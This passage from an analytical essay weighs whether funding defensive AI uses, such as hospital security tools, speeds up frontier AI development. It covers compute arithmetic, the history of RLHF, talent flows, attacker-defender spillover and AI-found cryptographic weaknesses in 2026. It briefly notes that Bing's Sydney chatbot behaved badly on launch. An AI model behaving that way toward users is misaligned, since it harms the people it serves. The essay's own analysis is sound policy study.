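- Nobody else would have supplied the money. If lenders would have covered most of it, the seven hours shrink towards zero.
- The extra chips don't come from another frontier developer. In a tight market, some of them would.
- The programme's fees grow as fast as everyone else's. If they stay at $100 million, its share falls by a factor of 3.5 each year, and after one year the seven hours have become two.

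The figures could be too low under other assumptions. If compute only doubled each year, the gain from the same share would be 12 hours. The formula also treats the programme as a fixed addition to compute, but the gain would keep increasing if the programme made compute grow faster year after year, for example by convincing investors that hospitals were a large new market.

The $105 billion figure could be too high or too low. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, which would halve the seven hours. If all the fees went to OpenAI, whose run rate is a little over $40 billion, they would bring its compute forward by about 17 hours. That would bring the frontier forward only if OpenAI were in the lead.

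Finally, the calculation assumes that reaching a level of compute a day sooner means reaching the matching level of ability a day sooner. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a reason to think so in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by how long a person would need for the software tasks that an AI can complete. In their model, this task length depends on training compute and on algorithms, which improve through experiments that also take compute. Task length and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional.

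Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but share training methods. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute in a nearly straight line across about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They don't consider this decisive. Their main model also leaves out human researchers. If progress also depends on researchers, and a hospital's fees don't increase their number, the seven-hour figure is too high. The model also excludes the possibility that AI improves its own software so quickly that compute no longer sets the pace, in which case the formula wouldn't apply.

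### Published estimates of other actions

People have also estimated the effect of larger events, such as the release of ChatGPT. In the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano discussed ChatGPT with a critic who thought it had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI. The critic estimated total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so this was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

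With g at 3.5, the formula converts an increase of 2 to 5% to 6 to 14 days, which is close to Christiano's guess. The agreement is weak support, because his guess was about investment in all AI, which may grow much more slowly than frontier compute. But if the fastest-growing consumer product in history brought the frontier forward by only a few weeks, a hospital programme could plausibly bring it forward by hours.

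The critic thought ChatGPT had a larger effect, because more of the money it attracted would go directly towards artificial general intelligence, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race. But the critic guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a dollar spent on applications speeds up the frontier only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research into general intelligence. If so, a $100 million grant to teams building hospital software would bring the frontier forward by about 40 minutes, the same as $10 million spent on that research.

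The economist Li Gan gives a more formal estimate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models the period between AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with half of all compute going to research. Moving one more percentage point of compute into research would shorten it by about three days, while halving the research share would lengthen it to 22.1 months.

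The simple formula gives larger effects, about five days for the extra point and six months for the halving, because it treats the change as if it had always been in place. In Gan's model, the change affects only research done after the period begins. For a programme that starts late, the formula may therefore overstate the effect by about half.

### What the lost time is worth

These delays are the t in B − vt. Suppose a push brings a protective tool forward by three months and frontier development by seven hours. The push is worthwhile if having the tool for a month is worth at least 1/330 of a month's delay at the frontier. If the push brings frontier development forward by three days instead, the fraction rises to about 1/30. Even these small fractions may be hard to reach, because a month's delay may be worth an enormous amount.

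Gan calculates the value of a month in terms of hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. The hazard summed over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When developers race at full speed, slowing down enough to take one more month lowers H by 0.083. Gan's baseline chance of catastrophe is 75%, so the extra month lowers it by about two percentage points.

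If the catastrophe killed everyone, two percentage points would equal about 160 million expected deaths, and seven hours would equal about 1.5 million. No tool that only keeps hospitals running could make up for that. A tool that reduced the chance of the catastrophe by one in 5,000 could, and a good system for detecting engineered pathogens might achieve that. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 10%, Gan's value for a month falls to 0.0063 of hazard. Seven hours would still equal about 400,000 expected deaths, which isn't negligible for anyone who accepts figures like these.

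Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, however, took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures for careful regulation, so the result mostly restates that group's judgement in monthly terms. It is also uncertain whether delay raises or lowers risk. Slower development gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes people to existing models for longer. In the baseline, an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add exposure and so do harm. Gan says nobody has measured how much protection safety research produces.

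How much a lost month matters also depends on when it is lost. Gan's model puts three quarters of the hazard in the last three months of an 18-month race, and it leaves out any safety work done before the race begins. Karnofsky thinks a slowdown would have been worth much less in the past, because people were doing little with the time they had, but he wanted AI development to slow down when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July 2025.

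In a comment on Conjecture's post, Christiano added that some of the lost time is regained later. If AI suddenly looks a year more advanced, very capable AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because building chips and training people still take time. Later progress would then be slower, making up the other half year. If later years are twice as valuable as present ones, losing a year now and regaining half a year later cancel out. Christiano still thought faster progress had probably been harmful since about the time of GPT-3. As very capable AI gets closer, less time remains for progress to slow down again.

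### When the benefit disappears

The protective tool can be replaceable, just as the developer's money can. In an appendix on when acceleration works, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways an effort to speed up an application can have no effect.

Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, leaving a funder little to speed up. A funder may also displace work that others would have done. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on a tool for patching hospital software, and a security firm responds by cancelling $8 million of its own work on the same problem. Hospitals gain only $2 million of extra work. Better AI can later outweigh the funder's contribution, because next year's models may be able to repeat this year's expensive work for almost nothing.

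New AI systems may also make the work irrelevant by making a tool unnecessary or stopping it from working. Deep learning, for example, made earlier translation software obsolete. A patching tool that depends on the quirks of one model may stop working when a new model replaces that one, even if no competitor appears.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't think these problems rule out acceleration. The market may take a year or two to adjust, and a funder can choose work that others are unlikely to replace:

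- Tools that few customers would pay for.
- Work that AI will be slow to automate, because it needs human input or biological experiments that can't be hurried.
- Improvements that pay off soon, because the near future is easier to predict.
- High-quality datasets, which remain useful when the models change.

A brief gain can also be valuable if it comes at a crucial moment, but that timing is partly luck. If faster development puts a detection system ahead for only six months, the lead helps mostly if an outbreak begins in that time. B therefore has to include the chance that none does. An early gain can last longer if it compounds, for example because the first hospitals to use a tool report faults that its makers then fix.

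They also suggest demonstrating that a tool is valuable so that companies take over the work. This makes the benefit last, but it may also draw more investment into AI, the hype effect they acknowledge in another appendix. A funder who succeeds this way raises both B and t.

### If the market would have done it anyway

Replaceability can count against the people who rely on it, because someone who says that frontier development would have happened anyway may have to admit that the protective tool would have too. The critic of RLHF made this objection to Christiano, arguing that his work made no difference if others would have developed the technique anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have.

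Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He also rejected the second half of the objection, because a harmful side effect still has to be compared with the benefit.

The objection is right when, without the programme, a single event would have led to both the tool's use and the developer's fees. Suppose hospitals would have bought the same tool from the same developer three months later. The programme then gives the hospitals three extra months of protection and the developer three extra months of fees, which is $25 million once instead of $100 million every year. Both B and t are then much smaller than they first appeared.

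Often, however, the people who could replace a developer's revenue are not the ones who could replace the tool. Investors, lenders and millions of other customers can make up for a hospital's fees, but the tool can be replaced only by someone willing to build it. Free pathogen screening has few potential backers, so a grant for it can have a large B even when t is almost zero. By contrast, many companies would sell a chatbot for booking appointments, and the developer would have found other customers, so the programme has little effect on either the benefits or the pace.

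The reverse can also happen. A government might guarantee a struggling developer's loans when nobody else would, in return for a security tool that several other companies were about to release. A funder therefore needs separate evidence that the developer could replace the fees and that nobody else would soon supply the tool.

### If many small pushes add up

Conjecture's warning that small contributions add up applies to programmes too. One programme paying $100 million a year would bring frontier development forward by about seven hours. A hundred of them would add 9.5% to compute and bring it forward by nearly four weeks, almost exactly a hundred times as much, so treating each programme's effect as zero would leave out those weeks.

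But the benefits add up as well. If each programme's benefit outweighs the harm from its own seven hours, a hundred programmes are usually worthwhile together. There are exceptions. The tenth patching tool for the same hospitals adds little protection, though its fees still count in full towards the speed-up. A hundred programmes might also persuade investors that a large new market exists, which one programme couldn't do. And each lost hour may do more harm as developers speed up, as it does in Gan's baseline.

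Christiano's comment on Conjecture's post includes an estimate of the total effect of alignment research. It multiplies three numbers:

- The number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1 to 10%.
- How much a safety researcher speeds up AI as a by-product, compared with someone who works on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- How much harm a month of faster AI progress does, compared with the good done by a month of faster safety research. He guessed ten times as much.

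Together these put the harm at 1 to 10% of the value of the safety work, and he thought further corrections would bring it nearer to 1%. But he said that many people in AI safety put the by-product at about 100% instead of 10%, and some put it at 1,000% for good alignment work. At 100%, the harm would be 10 to 100% of the benefit, and at 1,000% it would be 1 to 10 times the benefit. The conclusion depends on a number for which estimates differ by a factor of 100. A similar estimate for protective uses would require their share of developers' revenue, which is unpublished.

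The number of programmes one decision affects also matters. Karnofsky accepts that people should sometimes ask what would happen if everyone like them acted the same way, as with littering. He doesn't think the question suits AI companies, because many of their leaders don't share his fears and wouldn't stop if he stopped. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested it suited them better a few years earlier, when there were only two or three leading companies and their heads were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought the slowdown would have been moderate even then.

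A foundation deciding on one grant should therefore count about seven hours, because its decision doesn't cause ninety-nine others. A health ministry that writes purchasing rules for every hospital should count all the purchases that follow. Someone who advises funders in general that defensive deployment is nearly always worthwhile should compare the benefits of the whole sector with the full four weeks.

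## Whether techniques, talent and dangerous skills spill over

The fees one programme pays bring frontier development forward by only hours, because they are tiny compared with what other customers pay. The effect of know-how isn't limited by a project's spending, because a developer can copy a useful technique at almost no cost and apply it to every later model. A small project could therefore have an effect far out of proportion to its budget.

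Know-how can leak from an application to frontier developers, helping them build more capable models sooner. It can also leak from defenders to attackers, helping them break into the systems that the application protects. These leaks need separate evidence because the same knowledge may not help both groups. A better way of training language models may be very useful to OpenAI but useless to a criminal, while the opposite is true of a list of flaws in infusion pumps.

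### From alignment research to ChatGPT

The critics' main historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.

Christiano began working on the method full time at OpenAI in 2017. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most researchers he had talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train AI on. He wanted to show it could be done, because more ambitious plans for supervising AI, such as having models debate in front of a human judge, depend on the same techniques. An early attempt with language models looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving's team finished a first version in 2019, and Christiano's group then refined it until it seemed ready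 for production. Some colleagues began building it into products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Alignment research did supply a technique to a commercial chatbot, but people disagree about how much difference it made. Two earlier OpenAI models offer a rough comparison, since one learned by imitating answers that human reviewers had rated highly and its successor learned through RLHF. Christiano had seen tests in which the successor was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had already become. However, the two models may also have had different training data. Average scores on ordinary questions are also a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of users try to provoke it, and that behavior matters a great deal to a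 company deciding whether to launch.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provides some evidence on that point. It apparently launched in early 2023 without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Christiano's main critic called it "economically unviable". Others replied that the problem was poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Nobody ran the experiment that would have settled the matter, which was to train the same model on the same data with equal care, once with RLHF and once without.

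Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. His critic thought ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of that, or at least four to eight weeks. The critic's estimate is about ten times Christiano's, though the two don't cover quite the same work.

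Christiano also conceded that the benefit came later than he had hoped. He had expected the more ambitious methods to work with fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on other safety work. This lowers B in the comparison B − vt, whatever one believes about t.

### What developers learn from current applications

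RLHF spread easily into general AI development because it improves almost any chatbot. A tool for patching hospital software has a narrower purpose, so a critic must explain how it would help a developer build a better general model.

One way beneficial uses might make AI more capable is by giving developers customers' work to train on. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including refining it for specific tasks. Suppose a model repairs a flaw in an infusion pump's software. If the pump's maker has good automatic tests, the AI developer can turn the repair into an exercise, have the next model attempt it thousands of times and reinforce the attempts that pass.

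Developers have shown that such exercises work. It is an assumption that a hospital's repairs end up among them, and a contract that forbids training on the hospital's data can prevent that. It is also an assumption that a model that gets better at repairing pumps gets better at AI research. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged" because models excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, so skills evidently don't carry over equally to all tasks. But repairing a pump's software and building AI both involve writing code, so learning to repair pumps is more likely to improve a model's AI research than learning to sort disease reports.

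The evidence is better for coding agents that developers use in their own research. Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which would be pointless if the models were no help. This shows that coding ability speeds up frontier development, but not that selling coding tools to hospitals creates that ability. A developer that wants to automate its own engineering would build coding agents even without outside customers. Customers contribute know-how only if they reveal mistakes that the developer's own engineers would have missed.

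A method developed for one application has changed general AI at least once. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for machine translation. A commenter on Christiano's post cites it as an advance that came from ordinary language researchers, not alignment researchers. The transfer is beyond doubt in this case, but it happened years before anyone was selling the resulting models.

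Recent work in mathematics is harder to interpret. According to Bengio and colleagues, letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps has brought large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. One technique helped all three, so progress in one field can accompany progress in the others. But the developers were improving general models, and they might have found the technique without any project in mathematics. In biology, the best-known transfer went from general models to a protein tool, when the makers of AlphaFold borrowed the transformer's central mechanism. The idea that a protein tool would improve a general model in return is an assumption.

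### Where the people go

People also take techniques with them when they change jobs. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind. Christiano's critic said that when ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic was the only other leading developer with its own RLHF system, and that many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. OpenAI had published the basic method years earlier, so if the critic is right, the people who had worked on RLHF did more to spread it than the papers did.

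Christiano accepts part of this criticism. He thinks the best argument that his group did harm is that safety-minded people helped train language models at all, rather than anything particular to RLHF. He also suggested that ChatGPT may have mattered more by bringing people into the field than by the weeks it saved. His critic worried most about new competitors, because Google and Microsoft seemed less careful than the leading developers and their entry would make regulation harder.

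Applications can also keep people away from frontier developers, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt pointed out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital programme employs 20 engineers for two years, and five of them would otherwise have worked for a frontier developer. Frontier developers lose ten years of work. Afterwards, three engineers whom no frontier developer would have hired without this experience join one and each stay for four years, which adds 12 years. Overall, frontier developers gain two years of work. If only two engineers had made that move, frontier developers would have lost two years.

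Frontier developers also lose engineers to the programme before they gain any from it. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years should therefore count only the five engineers the programme kept away, while someone who expects it in ten years should also count everyone who moves to a frontier developer later.

A small change in hiring can reverse the result, so neither side should assume it knows the direction of the effect. Funders could find out with little effort by asking each team where its staff came from and where they went next. They would also need to ask what those people would have done without the programme, because it isn't responsible for an engineer joining OpenAI if they would have done so anyway.

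Restricting an application can also push people towards frontier developers. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) predicts that limits on using AI for cryptography will lead some American academics to move to Europe and others to join AI companies, where they will work in secret. The limits affect his own research, but if he is right, a rule meant to contain dangerous knowledge would move more of the people who have it to frontier developers.

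### When attackers use the same tool

A program that finds software flaws is equally useful to a hospital's security team and to a criminal. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) notes growing evidence that AI is used in real cyberattacks. It cites security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations. The analyses don't show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

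In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. They predicted more frequent and increasingly complex attacks as developers build models that are good at both defending and attacking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that they also expected AI to make advanced hacking skills cheaper. Many of the signatories sell AI or security services and benefit when customers feel urgency, but some have also made commercial sacrifices. For instance, OpenAI at first limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

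Whether a tool helps defenders on balance depends on how much each side gains from it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this with an "arms race ratio". It compares how much a little more AI helps an attacker break in with how much a little more AI helps the defender keep the attacker out. Below 1, extra AI does more for the defender. Above 1, it does more for the attacker. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

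R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

Here α is how much AI helps the attacker, N is the number of systems to defend, δ₀ is how well the defender's AI works, and s is how much of the available warning information the defender collects. The exponent ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how thinly the defender's attention spreads as systems are added. The parameter γ is how much a warning on one system helps detect attacks on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

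Suppose a hospital has ten systems, such as patient records, email and infusion pumps. Using invented values, let α = 1, δ₀s = 2 and ρ = 1, the last because the same few analysts watch everything. If the systems share no warnings (γ = 0), the ratio is 10/2 = 5, so extra AI helps the attacker five times as much as the defender. If every warning helps protect all ten (γ = 1), the ratio is 10/20 = 0.5, so extra AI helps the defender twice as much as the attacker. Extra AI helps the defender more once γ exceeds about 0.44.

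The formula can also show how a leak affects the hospital's advantage. Suppose a new tool makes the hospital's AI twice as effective. With full sharing, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If attackers obtain the same tool and it also doubles α, the ratio returns to 0.5 and the hospital loses the whole relative advantage it gained. The same happens if the programme's fees help pay for a more capable frontier model that doubles α, since Bono assumes that frontier progress determines how much AI helps attackers.

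In Bono's model, the ratio also rises as the defender spends more, because an attacker gains more from studying and evading an elaborate defence than a simple one. Defenders can search their own systems for flaws before attackers do, but Bono argues that this reduces the attackers' advantage without eliminating it. A hospital still has to fix each flaw it finds without stopping a pump in the middle of treatment.

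The formula therefore favours funding shared warnings. Some attacks can be detected only when many organisations compare what they see, and Bono argues, going beyond the model, that each has too little reason to pay for a system that mostly benefits others. Shared warnings come too late to stop a supplier from passing a compromised product to its customers, though they can help those customers notice what the attacker does next. But little of their benefit spills over to attackers, because a criminal who copied the software still wouldn't have the hospitals' alarms.

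### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In cryptography, it is hard to help defenders without also helping attackers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

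The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the world is replacing its older encryption with post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. He reasoned that if AI tests the new algorithms now, people can discard the weak ones before depending on them.

Later discoveries concerned encryption that people already use. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, advised operators of national security systems to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum standards. The advisory, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), cited recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The same day, US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

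In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet when testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and kept the methods secret. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

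Accounts differ on whether the companies stopped this research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked them to pause it and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, and that future rules might require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Grubbs recounts that the agency said its work with the companies was meant to protect them from foreign spies.

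The companies argued for continuing to test. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that testing makes cryptography stronger and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The events lend this some support, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, others with comparable models could probably find them too. Secrecy therefore gives defenders only a limited time to act.

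How much that time helps defenders depends on how quickly they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum standards over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The average hospital takes 491 days to apply a critical update. If it took as long to move to post-quantum standards, it would finish in April 2028, and replacing encryption is usually a bigger job. Moving sooner also doesn't protect data that adversaries already have, and the NSA warned that they are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

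Defenders would not have hurried without the warnings, but the warnings also revealed to every attacker that there was something to find. Issuing them was probably worthwhile because replacement standards already existed. Without those standards, the warnings would have pointed attackers towards a weakness that defenders had no way to remove.

Restrictions on models also hinder defenders. Grubbs reports that Anthropic now forbids people to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company expects its safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus model, but concedes that they may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. The affected sessions may include a large share of cryptographers' research sessions. Grubbs argues that engineers need these models to work out which systems are vulnerable and to design secure replacements.

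Defenders also find it harder to check their results. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run it. More subtle results often need human experts to check them. An attacker needs only an attack that works, but a defender has to judge whether a new algorithm will resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no single test can establish.

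### Which applications leak most

An application is most likely to help frontier developers if it involves writing code or doing research and a computer can check the results. Developers can then train a general model on the same kind of task, and may use that model's skills to build the next one. The risk is higher still if the developer keeps the customer's data. How useful a tool is to attackers depends mainly on whether its output works against other people's systems and how long defenders take to respond.

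The table applies these tests to several uses. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Use | Likely help to frontier developers | Likely help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters | None | None |
| Shared warnings between hospitals | Low | Low, unless attackers get into the shared data |
| Testing and installing existing patches | Moderate, because it produces checkable coding tasks | Low |
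| Finding new software flaws | High, for the same reason and because it needs stronger coding skills | High until users install the patches |
| Finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Moderate, through skills in mathematics | Very high until users replace the encryption |

A funder can often keep most of the benefit by choosing a part of the same job that is less likely to spread dangerous skills. In ARPA-H's planned hospital software, for example, attackers would gain much more from the part that finds flaws than from the part that installs patches. Hospitals already have critical updates waiting, so software that only tested and installed those updates could protect them without finding new flaws.

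## Beneficial uses as a political argument for faster development

A beneficial use of AI can help frontier developers, even if it brings them no money or know-how, by giving lawmakers a reason not to restrain them. The argument is that AI will cure diseases and raise incomes, and that rules will cause deaths by slowing it down.

Lobbyists and officials both make versions of the argument that AI's benefits justify faster development. *America First AI Agenda*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, cites the prospect of cures for diseases that "cut American lives short". TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, ran an advertisement that showed doctors using AI to detect cancer before it spreads. At the same time, its president, Linda Moore, called for a federal framework that would avoid "a 50-state patchwork of laws". According to the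 U.S. Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page, winning a race for global dominance in AI "will usher in a new era of human flourishing".

### The medical progress Amodei expects

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed account of the benefits. He guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. By powerful AI he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would not only analyse data but also plan and direct experiments as a senior scientist does.

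Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He also thinks scientists could have made many of these discoveries sooner. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If the delay was due to a lack of talented researchers, a vast supply of talented AI researchers might make such discoveries ten times as often. He doubts they could make them a hundred times as often, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

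Amodei calls these predictions guesses, and CRISPR is an example that favours his argument. Other advances may have depended on years of data collection that more talent could not have shortened.

He said he concentrates on the risks of AI because they are the only obstacle to this future. He did not write the essay as an argument against rules, and by 2026 he was calling for slower frontier development. His example shows that someone can expect enormous benefits from AI and still want to slow its development.

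### Which AI, and which rules

A rule leads to more deaths only if it delays the particular AI that would have prevented them. People who make this argument usually don't show that the rule would cause such a delay, and whether it would depends on both the benefit and the rule.

| Source of the benefit | Effect of a rule on using AI | Effect of a rule on training stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| A model that already exists, such as a cancer-screening tool | May delay the benefit | Leaves the benefit largely intact |
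| A stronger model that nobody has built yet | May delay the benefit once the model exists | Delays the benefit |

The doctors in TechNet's advertisement already have their screening tool. If every developer stopped training larger models, the tool would still work and other hospitals could still buy it. Its success is therefore a reason to help hospitals adopt AI, but it doesn't justify training a stronger model.

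A supporter of faster development could reply that today's useful tools came from past frontier models, so stopping earlier would have prevented them. This is often true, but it makes the argument one about future benefits, most of which would still be available after a delay. For example, if powerful AI could find a cure in 2030, it could still find it in 2031 after a one-year delay.

### The toll of a delay

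If powerful AI were delayed, its cures would still come, but some patients would die before they did. Amodei's numbers can be used to estimate how long patients might wait. If powerful AI makes medicine advance ten times as fast, ten years bring a century of progress. If it arrives a year late, medicine makes one ordinary year of progress in the meantime and then needs 9.9 years to make the other 99. The same cures arrive after 10.9 years instead of ten, or about 11 months late.

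Barnett of Mechanize estimated that each year of delay would result in roughly 100 million deaths. That is too high at present, since only about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Using 60 million and keeping his other assumptions, a year's delay would be justified if it reduced extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points, rather than 1.25.

Most safety rules would delay AI by much less than a year. On the same assumptions, a reporting requirement that delayed frontier development by one day would lead to about 164,000 deaths. It would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 50,000. People concerned about deaths from delay therefore have good reason to ask how long a rule would delay AI, but they can't conclude that every rule would cause more deaths than it prevents.

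Patients also wait for reasons unrelated to AI. Amodei notes that regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines in nine months, much faster than usual, and thinks they could arguably have done it in about two. Approving a vaccine like that in two months instead of nine would save as much time as getting powerful AI seven months sooner, without the danger of speeding up AI development.

### The fight over state AI laws

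American lawmakers have argued since 2025 over pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. That May, House Republicans added a provision to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, led 77 organisations in opposing it, arguing that Congress would wipe out state laws without putting federal protections in their place. Under a later version, states that refused the moratorium would have lost federal broadband money (Poynter, 2025). The proposal failed that summer, partly because some Republicans opposed it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

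The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original law.

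In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new requirements on AI developers to disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. In November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan called for letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Congress had not passed a pre-emption law by the end of that month.

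The claim that rules cause deaths is a weak argument for the FRONTIER Act. Under the Act, states could still regulate how hospitals use AI, and such rules might delay a cancer-screening tool. But states could no longer impose new duties on developers to report dangerous incidents, and those duties would hardly affect the tool.

### Who paid for the advertisements, and what they argued

Campaigns for lighter regulation seldom relied on medicine.

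- Meta has given tens of millions of dollars to the American Edge Project, which bought more than 150 Facebook advertisements in early 2024. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* found two recurring arguments in them, that regulation would harm small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. The group's television spot of May 2025 warned that "America can't lose this race to China", according to Axios (2025).
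- Meta also put tens of millions into a fund for state elections. Its spokesperson argued that badly drafted state laws could hurt the country in the race with China, as OODA Loop reported.
- Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Fortune (2025) named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its backers. The group mainly promotes AI's economic benefits. In November 2025 it launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy, with plans for 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week (Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025)).
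- Building America's Future, which Musk and other donors fund, quoted Trump's claim that state rules would hold up innovation and economic growth.
- The Innovation Council showed a chatbot with a blue mohawk renaming Father's Day "Non-Gestating Parents' Day". A voiceover then asked viewers to call Congress in support of pre-emption, as The Daily Wire described.
- A marketing firm called Urban Legend appears to have run at least two dozen campaigns in which influencers shared articles about AI, mostly without disclosing payment. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that most of them attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or supported the administration's policy on China and AI chips, including chip sales to China.

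TechNet, the exception, spent $25 million on a campaign about AI's benefits that featured vaccines, early cancer detection and cyber defence. The campaigns described here are those that reporters and the groups publicised, so they may not represent all the advertising. But they suggest that political strategists expected to win more support by talking about China and jobs and appealing to resentment of "woke" technology than by talking about cures.

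The argument about China also gives a reason for urgency that the medical argument lacks. A cure can usually wait a year, but the loss could be permanent if a rival gained lasting power in that year. Amodei's essay contains both arguments. He hoped AI would benefit everyone, but he also wanted democracies to gain the lead over authoritarian states by "scaling quickly" and limiting those states' access to chips.

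### Whether there is a race to win

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the idea that the United States must win an AI race at all costs. They quote officials and lobbyists who use that idea to argue against regulation, including a trade association leader who called the ten-year moratorium on regulation "important in the race against China".

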